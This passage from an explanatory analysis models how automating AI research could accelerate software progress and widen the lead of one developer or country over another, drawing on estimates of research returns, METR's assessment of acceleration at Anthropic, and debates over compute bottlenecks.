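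Better tools, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents, can raise the limit. AI researchers have an advantage over people here, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share every experiment log. Trammell argues that the outcome depends on how fast such tools improve once the number of AI researchers takes off. If they improve at least as fast as the workforce grows, the standard result holds. If they lag somewhat, the explosion still happens but more slowly. If they improve only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation speeds up progress but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely. The gap between two countries would then behave as it does when r is 1, even if estimates of r from past data were higher.

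Nobody has measured how fast these tools improve. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to find when extra agents stop helping. An estimate of r below 1 would still be good evidence against an intelligence explosion, because a limit on how many agents can help can only slow progress.

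### Why r may be higher

The estimates leave out a lot of software progress. Most cover pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, but not later steps such as fine-tuning and the programs that let a model use tools. Forethought reckons that these and other gains, which multiply the gains from better pretraining, could up to double r. Counting new abilities, as well as getting the same abilities with less compute, could plausibly double it again.

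Counting researchers may also miss how much their ability matters. Tadepalli points out that the standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If no number of them could, a smarter model is worth more than the equation allows, and the estimate of r is too low. But Ho and Whitfill note that if A measured intelligence instead of efficiency, it might have grown much more slowly, which would lower the estimate of r.

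AI companies also borrow ideas from universities, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly. Counting academic work would therefore reduce the growth rate of inputs and increase r. Ho and Whitfill's other assumption, that software has improved at a constant rate, also looks doubtful. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration in three measures of AI ability at about the time the first reasoning models came out in 2024. These measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, so the acceleration may be narrower than it looks, although programming is a large part of AI research.

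These corrections are large and move the estimate in opposite directions. Forethought's range of 0.5 to 2 is still a fair summary, and the newest estimate, 1.07, is near its middle. The evidence does not establish whether the true value is above or below 1.

### How fast progress would accelerate

If r is above 1, progress accelerates, but the acceleration could be slow. Its speed depends on λ − β and on how fast software is improving at the start.

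For one case, Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's results for the three fields, which gave a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so r is 1.39 and λ − β is 0.39. Each time the software level doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. The growth rate rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings.

A recent estimate is that software improvements alone double the efficiency of AI training every 4.5 months. If the first doubling takes that long, the next three would take 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months, and the first nine would take about 17 months in total. By then, AI developers would make as much progress in about five weeks as they now make in a year.

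One problem with the inputs is that λ is above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Ho and Whitfill themselves call such values unrealistic. They hope that the ratio λ/β is sound even if the data are too poor to fix λ and β separately. The ratio, if sound, is enough to determine whether progress accelerates, but the speed depends on the separate values. If r stays at 1.39, the tenfold increase takes 23 months instead of 17 when λ is 1, and two and a half years when λ is 0.75.

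The second problem is that Chan and colleagues assumed a faster starting pace than the one used to estimate r. They assumed that software initially doubles every 4.5 months, or improves a little over sixfold a year, while Ho and Whitfill's calculation for OpenAI used threefold. If software had improved sixfold a year with the same growth in staff and compute, Ho and Whitfill's method would have given an r of 1.6 instead of 0.96. So either r is higher than Ho and Whitfill measured, or progress starts more slowly than Chan and colleagues assumed.

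### Adding a second developer

Chan and colleagues apply the equation to one developer. The calculations from here on are illustrations that use their numbers for two.

The two developers have the same chips and the same λ, β and c, and neither learns from the other. Before full automation, both double their software level every 4.5 months. The leader automates its research at month 0, when its software level is 1, and its growth rate then rises from its previous pace. After 3, 6 or 12 months, the follower reaches the same software level, automates its research and repeats the leader's path.

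Solving the equation gives the leader's software level after t months:

A(t) = [1 − (λ−β) · g · t]^(−1/(λ−β))

where g is the growth rate at the start, 0.154 per month. With λ − β at 0.39, the bracket shrinks to 0.28 by month 12, and the software level is about 26 times its starting value. A follower six months behind is where the leader was at month 6, at about 3.1. The ratio between them is 8.4.

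| Months since the leader automated | Leader's software level | Ratio with a 3-month lead | Ratio with a 6-month lead | Ratio with a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 6.7 |
| 6 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 7.9 |
| 9 | 7.4 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 12 |
| 12 | 26 | 3.6 | 8.4 | 26 |
| 15 | about 380 | 14 | 51 | about 230 |

The lead in clock time never changes, as in the earlier example of a constant tenfold speed-up. Acceleration alone therefore cannot produce the lengthening lead that Anthropic forecasts. The lead can lengthen only if the two countries differ in some way, such as in how many chips they have.

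The ratio grows, whereas under steady growth it would stay at the first-row values of 1.6, 2.5 and 6.3. A six-month lead equals about 14 months of progress at the old pace by month 12, and just over two years by month 15.

Most of the widening comes late. For a six-month lead, the ratio rises only from 2.5 to 4.4 over the first nine months, a change that might be hard to detect with the benchmarks used to compare American and Chinese models. It then grows more than tenfold in six months. The late figures are also the least reliable, because the equation reaches infinity shortly before month 17, which nobody expects software to do. Ord treats such a point as a sign that something the equation leaves out, such as a limit on how good software can get, must take over earlier.

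### If returns are lower, or the start is faster

The next table repeats the calculation for month 12 with other values of r. All the cases start from the same pace.

| Returns to research effort | Ratio with a 3-month lead | Ratio with a 6-month lead | Ratio with a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 2 (λ = 1) | 16 | 50 | about 170 |
| r = 1.39 (λ = 1.40) | 3.6 | 8.4 | 26 |
| r = 1.39 (λ = 1) | 2.3 | 4.6 | 13 |
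| r = 1.07 (λ = 1) | 1.7 | 2.8 | 7.2 |
| r = 1 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| r = 0.7 (λ = 1) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.9 |

When r is 1, the ratio between leader and follower stays constant. When r is 0.7, it shrinks, because both slow down along the same path, and the follower is always at an earlier, faster stage of it. With a six-month lead, a ratio that starts at 2.5 falls to 1.8 after one year and 1.5 after two, even though the leader is still six months ahead.

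With Tadepalli's r of 1.07, the gap is almost the same as under steady growth. Progress accelerates, but it would take more than seven years to become ten times as fast. So for a lead of a few months, whether r is well above 1 matters more than whether it is above 1 at all, although the second question gets most of the attention.

The starting pace of software improvement matters just as much. In Chan and colleagues' case, a six-month lead gives a ratio of 8.4 at month 12 if software is improving sixfold a year at month 0, but 2.3 if it is improving threefold a year.

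Progress could also be much faster from the start. A developer that replaces thousands of researchers with the equivalent of millions might speed up immediately, whereas Chan and colleagues assume that progress on the day of full automation is no faster than it is today. Forethought's examples start with a doubling time of one month. Even with r at 0.7, where each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, software would then improve about thirtyfold in the first year. Forethought compares that with the yearly improvement in today's best AI systems, including the gains from more and better chips.

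A jump of this size opens a gap even when returns are low. Suppose r is 0.7, the leader's doubling time drops to one month at full automation, and the follower's does the same six months later. Just before the follower automates, the leader is 11 times ahead. The ratio falls to about 3 by month 12 and to less than 2 by month 24. With r at 1, the ratio would reach 64 and stay there. With Chan and colleagues' values of λ and β, the equation reaches infinity in under four months, before a follower six months behind automates.

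## When the acceleration starts and when it ends

The start of the acceleration determines how soon a six-month lead turns into a larger gap, and its end determines how long the follower stays far behind. AI companies are handing research over to AI gradually, so the leader's pace can rise well before full automation. Software must also run out of room for improvement eventually. The equation for software growth leaves out both the early rise and the limit, because it starts on the day AI takes over all the research and has growth continue forever.

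### How much AI has to help

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates how useful AI must be to researchers before progress can keep accelerating without any growth in staff or chips. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the combined benchmark score used for the four-month estimate of the lag between open and closed models. One point on the index is a small step, equal to the gain from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8.

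They follow a one-point gain around the loop. A more capable model increases research effort by some proportion, x. The extra effort raises the software level, by an amount that depends on the returns to research effort, r. The higher software level then raises capability. Progress keeps accelerating if one point comes back as more than one point:

r · x · 6.5 > 1

The 6.5 comes from past models, whose scores rose by about 4.5 points for each doubling of training compute, or 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase. The economists assume that better software has the same effect as more compute. They set r at 1, because software and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. To meet the condition, x must then be above 1/6.5, or about 15%. Anthropic would meet it if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research at least 15% more productive.

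The economists roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers later said that Claude made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain spread over 16 points gives that 9%. The economists think even this is too high, because people overestimate how much AI helps them and because labour is only one ingredient of research.

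This is the same threshold as before, in different units. After full automation, research effort rises in proportion to the software level, so each additional point raises effort by 15%, and whether progress accelerates depends on whether r is above 1. The new version also covers the period before full automation, when AI helps with only some of the work.

The conclusion that AI is still below the threshold depends on r being close to 1. If r is 1.39, the value Chan and colleagues used, the threshold falls to 11%. If r is 2, it falls below 8%, so 9% would be enough. The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI went from helping a little to helping a lot, so the latest points are probably worth more than the first. Two of the economists, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, wrote in a July note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, that they could not rule out "an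 extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

### How much of the research AI already does

In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes an index of how much of the company's research Claude does. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work logs, chat messages and documents, and sorted them into 378 narrow categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded the AI's role from no involvement to full autonomy.

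On this scale, Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, meaning it completed that share under only high-level supervision, up from below 1% in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously. Claude models also graded the work, so the trend is more informative than the level.

Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's curve and got near-full automation by the end of 2027 (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The curve covers only about half a year, and the last tasks to be automated may be the hardest. One of them could be choosing what to work on, which Ord expects to hold research back. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic test of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

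OpenAI reported how much its researchers spend on coding agents, in a chart reproduced by Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI. The median researcher's daily spending rose from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the last jump came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The spending shows that researchers find the agents worth paying for, but the figures don't measure how much faster the research goes.

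### Whether progress has already sped up

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current speed-up and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further acceleration over the next year.

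Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Most of the tasks also have clear answers, and AI may improve fastest on tasks of that kind.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in a comment on the assessment, posted in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Nobody credited coding agents for that speedup, since the agents were still poor. Anthropic's models show a similar doubling in their rate of improvement in late 2025, which could be the same one-off gain from reinforcement learning, arriving a year later.

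METR partly agrees, since it thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025 than they do now. If the cause was a one-off gain, Anthropic's pace would stay at its new level, whereas growing help from AI should keep increasing it.

OpenAI's own data show a larger change. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models on the company's own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to these losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), an analysis for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

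Progress that is seven times as fast on this measure does not mean that AI research is going seven times as fast. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that the loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example of how much that stage can matter: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149.

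OpenAI may also have been catching up. The forum post *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If the steep fall came from delayed human research and larger training runs, AI need not have caused it.

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, says METR's findings led him to expect full automation much sooner, because AI is already better at research than he had realised and is improving faster. He is only moderately more confident than before that progress will keep accelerating afterwards, and thinks it "could go either way". Even if progress doesn't keep accelerating, he expects full automation to make it two to three times as fast.

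If the American leaders now move at twice their old pace and a Chinese follower gets the same boost six months later, a six-month lead is worth 12 months of progress at the old pace. Using METR's range instead of a doubling, it is worth 7 to 17 months. The gap would have widened already, even though AI still leads only about a quarter of the research at Anthropic. It would widen further only if the pace kept rising.

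### A model with a limit

Davidson and Thomas Houlden modelled what happens after full automation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their starting point is AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. The stock of chips stays fixed. Four numbers then determine how software improves:

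- **The initial speed-up.** Software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times as fast as before, with a median of 8.
- **Returns to research effort.** After an allowance for scarce compute, r starts between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- **The distance to the limit.** Software can improve by the equivalent of 6 to 16 years of recent AI progress before it can improve no further.
- **The penalty for parallel work.** A parameter p captures how much less each researcher adds when many work at once.

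The initial speed-up is far below 900-fold because the new researchers duplicate one another's work and share the same chips. Forethought drew partly on a survey of five AI researchers. When asked directly, the respondents expected overall AI progress to be about five times as fast, which implies that software progress would be ten times as fast if software accounts for half of overall progress. When they estimated each source of the speed-up separately, their answers implied that software progress would be 28 times as fast.

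The distance to the limit is even less certain. Forethought estimates that AI training could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning. It then adds possible further gains from sources such as better data and learning methods, but admits that this part is largely guesswork.

In the model, each doubling of the software level takes

2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. If r is 1.2 and p is 0.3, that is 0.97, so the second doubling takes 3% less time than the first. After every doubling, r falls by a fixed amount, and it reaches zero at the limit. Progress can therefore accelerate at first and slow down later. With r starting at 1.2 and the limit ten years of progress away, r drops below 1 after less than two years' worth of progress. Most of the remaining improvement happens while progress is slowing.

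Forethought ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random from these ranges. At least three years of AI progress fitted into one year in about 60% of runs, and at least ten years did in about 20%. For progress fitted into four months, the figures were 40% and 10%. A year of AI progress here means a year at the recent pace, from software and chips together. Software accounts for only half of that progress, so fitting three years of AI progress into one takes six years' worth of software progress.

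The capability gap equals the leader's progress over the length of its lead, so these results convert directly into gaps. A 60% chance of three years of progress in one year therefore means a 60% chance that a follower 12 months behind will at some point be at least three years behind in capability. For shorter leads, the table below relies on the fact that the fastest six months of a year must contain at least half of that year's progress. The conversion is an illustration based on Forethought's results, which cover a single developer.

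| Forethought's result | Chance | Widest gap with a 3-month lead | Widest gap with a 6-month lead | Widest gap with a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years of progress in one year | about 60% | at least 9 months | at least 18 months | at least 3 years |
| 3 years of progress in 4 months | about 40% | at least 2¼ years | at least 3 years | at least 3 years |
| 10 years of progress in one year | about 20% | at least 2½ years | at least 5 years | at least 10 years |
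| 10 years of progress in 4 months | about 10% | at least 7½ years | at least 10 years | at least 10 years |

With a six-month lead, the widest gap has a roughly even chance of exceeding about two years and perhaps a one-in-five chance of exceeding five. Forethought warns against trusting the exact numbers. The model leaves out growth in the stock of chips, which would speed up progress, and pauses for safety checks or legal review, which would slow it down.

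### When the gap peaks and closes

The gap is widest when the lead covers the leader's fastest months. The next table shows one run of Forethought's model for two developers, with inputs near the middle of its ranges: an eightfold initial speed-up in software, r starting at 1.2, a limit ten years of progress away, and p at 0.3. The last four columns are in years of progress at the pace both developers had before automating their research.

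| Months since the leader automated | Leader's progress | Gap with a 3-month lead | Gap with a 6-month lead | Gap with a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 9 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| 12 | 4.3 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 4.3 |
| 18 | 5.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| 24 | 5.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.3 |

With a six-month lead, the gap peaks at about two and a half years in the seventh or eighth month. The follower is more than a year behind for roughly 14 months. By month 24 the gap is smaller than it was before anyone automated AI research, because the leader has used up the easier improvements and the follower is still making them.

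If software improved at full speed until it hit the limit, the gap would close more abruptly. A leader with a six-month lead would stop improving at the limit and stay ahead until the follower reached it exactly six months later.

Either way, the gap closes only if the follower has enough chips to run its own research and the leader does not use its advantage to stop it.

The leader could also try to outgrow everyone else in the meantime. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill between companies or countries could become large differences in power. Suppose a leader has ten followers, each six months behind and with as many chips as the leader. Under steady growth with a software ratio of 2.5, the leader always supplies a fifth of the group's AI labour. On Chan and colleagues' accelerating path, the ratio reaches 51 by month 15, and the leader supplies 84%.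 One country can therefore outgrow the rest combined without starting out larger than they are, but only while progress accelerates.

Once all 11 reach the same limit, the leader's share falls to one eleventh. To stay ahead after that, the leader would have to use its temporary software lead to gain something the followers cannot get just by waiting, such as a much larger stock of chips.

### Accelerations that end early

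Progress may slow long before software reaches its limit. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of model training than others, which would produce "growth spurts". Suppose training involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any compute, training would still need half as much as before. Some parts also have limited room to improve. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can get at most twice as fast.

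A spurt of this kind affects the lead only briefly. The leader gets its twofold gain first, the follower gets the same gain six months later, and the old ratio returns. A spurt could also be narrow, with AI becoming very good at tasks that computers can check, including much of programming and mathematics, while improving slowly at everything else. The follower could then be years behind in AI research but only months behind in work that involves dealing with people.

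Some new methods also give most of their benefit only in larger training runs, which is one reason past estimates of r may be too high for a fixed stock of chips. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example of a method that improves efficiency by 10% in a small run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times the size. Davidson thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and training runs do not grow that much in that time. He wants AI companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

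### Leads shorter than one generation

The equation also assumes that every improvement helps the AI researchers immediately. In practice, some improvements have to wait for the next model, which a developer must train, test and deploy before it can help build its successor. The generation time is how long one such cycle takes.

Ord points out that if each generation of AI takes a fixed time, growth can't become infinite in a finite time. Only a limited number of generations fit into a year, and each multiplies the software level by a finite amount. Growth can still accelerate, because each generation may bring a larger improvement than the last.

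The difference is large even over a year. If research effort increases only when a new generation starts work, every four months, the same values from Chan and colleagues give a software level of 5.4 at month 12, instead of 26. The level is 12 at month 16, instead of about 4,000. At month 24 it is about 100, whereas in the original equation it becomes infinite before month 17.

When progress comes in generations, a lead means making each jump in capability earlier. If the lead is three months and a generation takes four, the leader puts each new model to work three months before the follower does. The two are then level for a month, until the leader's next model arrives. In the example, the ratio around month 12 alternates between 1.9 and 1.

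With a six-month lead, the leader is sometimes one generation ahead and sometimes two. The ratio is 3.3 from month 12 to month 14 and 1.9 from month 14 to month 16, both well below the 8.4 that the equation without generations gave for month 12. Just before the leader's next release is a poor time to judge the lead, because the follower may look nearly level then.

A short lead keeps the follower close behind only if generations stay long. If AI researchers cut the generation time from four months to one, a three-month lead becomes three generations. Forethought tested a version of its model in which developers use some of their software gains to shorten training runs, and its main conclusion held. Developers can also add some improvements, such as better tools or code that runs an existing model more cheaply, without training a new model. A generation of these improvements could take days.

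### Limits on parallel research

Trammell's limit on parallel research works differently from generation time. Trammell claims that beyond some number, extra researchers stop helping, whereas under Forethought's parameter p, each extra researcher helps less than the last but still helps. If Trammell is right, there is a shortest possible doubling time, at least until developers find better ways to coordinate AI researchers.

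That shortest doubling time caps the gap at

largest ratio = 2^(lead / shortest doubling time)

If software takes at least a month to double, a three-month lead can produce a ratio of at most 8, a six-month lead at most 64, and a 12-month lead at most about 4,100. If the shortest doubling time is instead two weeks, the cap for a six-month lead rises from 64 to roughly 8,000.

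## Allowing for a shortage of computing power for experiments

The supply of chips also limits how much extra AI researchers can help, because testing an idea takes compute. A new training method may help a small model and do nothing for a large one, so researchers have to test it on models of several sizes.

This testing uses most of AI developers' research compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI spent 90% of its R&D compute on experiments and 10% on final training runs. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews with AI researchers, most of whom said the main limit on a speed-up was how long experiments take to run. One said that a backlog of tasks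 was already waiting for compute, so plentiful AI labour would not help enormously.

AIs that do research also run on chips that could otherwise run experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months.

### The ceiling on research effort

Suppose a research project takes one week of thinking and one week of computing. If the thinking becomes instantaneous, the project takes one week instead of two, so no number of extra researchers can more than double the pace. In practice, researchers can also reduce the computing by choosing experiments more carefully or running smaller ones. The maximum speed-up depends on how much computing they can avoid this way.

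Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. Here the inputs are research labour, L, and compute for experiments, K. The standard equation, a production function with constant elasticity of substitution, combines them into research effort, E:

E = [w · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−w) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K, L and E all equal 1 before automation. The weight w sets how much compute matters at that point. If w is one half, 1% more compute or 1% more labour raises effort by half a percent. E then goes into the same growth equation as before, but it no longer rises in proportion to AI labour.

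If σ is below 1, the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and effort can never exceed

ceiling = (1/w)^(σ/(1−σ))

With equal weights, that is 2^(σ/(1−σ)). The project with two separate weeks of work corresponds to σ = 0.5.

| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | about 6 |
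| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | about 1,000 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |

A σ of 0.8 and a σ of 1 give nearly the same result with ten times the labour, but their results differ almost fourfold with 1,000 times the labour. A small increase in σ, from 0.8 to 0.91, also raises the ceiling from 16 to about 1,000.

The ceiling also depends on the weights. In Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, compute took about two thirds of the research budget. Setting w to two thirds lowers the ceiling from 16 to 5 at a σ of 0.8, and from about 1,000 to about 60 at a σ of 0.91. The AI Futures Project says that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labour. That ratio would lower the two ceilings to about 2 and 5, although OpenAI's total compute bill also pays for work other than research.

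A ceiling makes a lasting intelligence explosion much harder to achieve. Without a shortage of compute, progress accelerates after full automation if the returns to research effort, r, are above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight must be above 1, so with equal weights r must be above 2. If σ is below 1, labour's contribution keeps shrinking as AI researchers multiply, and no value of r is high enough to sustain the acceleration forever. The exception would be if ideas got easier to find as software improved, but then a fixed team of human researchers could set off an explosion without any AI, which seems unlikely.

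Most figures for σ come from other parts of the economy. Tadepalli notes that models of AI-driven growth usually set it between 0.5 and 0.67, based on how well machines and workers replace each other across the whole economy. Tadepalli's own baseline is 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, but this σ describes how well one research task can make up for another. The model leaves out compute for experiments, so the 49% of Tadepalli's combinations that led to an explosion don't allow for a shortage of it.

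### Two estimates from the same four companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ at AI developers themselves. They collected 27 observations, one per company per year, covering DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023.

Over that decade, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace labour with compute would respond by buying much more compute per researcher. A company that needs the two in fixed proportions would keep the mix about the same, and compute would take a falling share of its budget. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated σ from the equation

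ln(compute per researcher) = σ · ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

with a separate constant for each company. They found a σ of 2.58. Each time wages doubled relative to the price of compute, companies used about six times as much compute per researcher. If that estimate is right, labour and compute are good substitutes and there is no ceiling. With equal weights, 1,000 times the labour would raise effort about 330-fold.

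Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute as an input with the number of frontier experiments a company can run. These experiments test ideas at close to full size, so they need more compute as leading models grow. The number is the company's research compute divided by the compute it uses for training. Training runs grew so fast that each frontier experiment became more expensive even though chips became cheaper. The price of an experiment rose faster than wages, and wages took a falling share of spending. This would be expected if companies can't easily replace experiments with researchers' work, because they would then spend more on experiments as the price rises.

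This version gave a σ of −0.10. σ can't be negative in the equation, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, unlimited AI researchers would add nothing unless the company could also run more frontier experiments.

Whitfill and Wu repeated both calculations with different data and methods:

| Data or method | σ with compute as the input | σ with frontier experiments as the input |
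|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for other influences | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The estimates of σ in the first column are less stable than the paper suggests when it describes the results as similar in every check. One estimate is 0.89, which is below 1 and would restore a ceiling of a few hundred. The estimate for 2020 onwards is too imprecise to show whether σ is above 1.

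The second column is steadier, partly because of how Whitfill and Wu built the data. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company spent a third as much on it as on training compute each year, the ratio a press report gave for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments constant. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second calculation, so the estimate depends only on how headcount moved with relative wages. If the true ratio changed much over the decade, both estimates could be wrong, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the second could be badly wrong.

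Each version has an argument in its favor, and the first has better data. But if raw compute were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed σ, and it changed σ completely.

Whitfill and Wu co-wrote Cunningham and colleagues' paper, which describes these findings as inconclusive. The best way to determine σ would be for an AI company to give its research teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. That would be expensive, although AI labour could replace some of the human labour. A cheaper way is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

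### Why the ceiling may be high

Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that estimates from the rest of the economy make the shortage look worse than it is. He was replying to researchers at Epoch AI, who had cited an estimate of 0.7 for US manufacturing. With equal weights, that estimate would cap the speed of software progress at about six times today's.

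He argues partly that the estimates are weak evidence about such a large change. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while AI could multiply research labour by thousands. In the equation, doubling the labour raises effort 1.33-fold if σ is 0.5 and 1.41-fold if σ is 1, a difference that is easy to lose among measurement errors. The difference matters for much larger increases in labour, which can at most double effort if σ is 0.5 but can raise it without limit if σ is 1.

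Substitution also gets easier with time. A factory that doubles its workers but keeps the same machines produces little more in the first year, but over decades its owners find ways of working that suit the new mix. Long-run estimates of σ are therefore higher, and a value of 1 fits long-run economic growth well. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks, but some of that reorganisation would need experiments, so it may take longer than he suggests.

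The economic estimates also account for the number of workers but not for how good they are. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median answer was that a company would progress about six times as fast if everyone were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Smarter researchers choose better experiments, so they get more out of the same chips.

Davidson's most important point for the equation is that experiments need less compute as software improves. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of the same ability. Effective compute for experiments then grows along with AI labour even though the stock of chips stays fixed, and no ceiling applies.

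A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the frontier matter, and that better software doesn't increase the number of these experiments a company can run because it also makes frontier models larger in effect. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to learn from experiments that use a shrinking fraction of the company's compute. Davidson also replies that software progress hasn't slowed over the past ten years, even though the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments because training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI chips. The second reply is strong evidence against a σ near zero, but weaker evidence against a σ of 0.7 or 0.8 because companies hired many more researchers over the same years.

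He also thinks some routes to better AI need few large experiments, such as writing better programs around an existing model. If developers lack the compute for one route, they can switch to another. No one knows how much the routes that need few large experiments can improve AI by themselves.

Finally, Davidson finds the low ceilings implausible in themselves. He doubts that unlimited superintelligent researchers would raise the pace less than tenfold, since they could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and improve every part of the process. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, and he accepts that a sceptic could believe in a lower maximum.

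His best guess is that σ lies between 0.83 and 1, so the ceiling is at least about 30. A shortage of compute would then barely slow the early part of an intelligence explosion but could stop it later. He estimates a 10% to 40% chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year without more chips.

### Whether today's mix is balanced

The ceilings in the table assume that labour and compute matter equally today. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects that nothing guarantees this. A company with all of OpenAI's chips but a single slow researcher could set both inputs to 1, apply a σ of 0.7, and conclude that unlimited researchers would make progress only a few times as fast. That would be wrong, because the real OpenAI has the same chips and many more researchers, and it progresses much faster than that. A company with thousands of researchers and almost no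 computing power could similarly underestimate how much more chips would help.

Greenblatt also cites history as evidence against a low σ. Compute for AI experiments has grown roughly 100-million-fold since 2012, while the number of researchers has grown perhaps 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, and companies still buy as many chips as they can. If σ were low, labour would have become the scarce input long ago, extra chips would be nearly worthless, and companies would spend a falling share of their money on them.

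Davidson defends the assumption of balance by arguing that neither researchers nor compute can be close to useless at the margin, since companies pay very high salaries for good researchers and those researchers keep asking for more compute. But he accepts that the historical argument supports a σ above 0.83 when the input is raw compute. The argument is weaker when the input is frontier experiments, because their number has not grown 100-million-fold and may have fallen.

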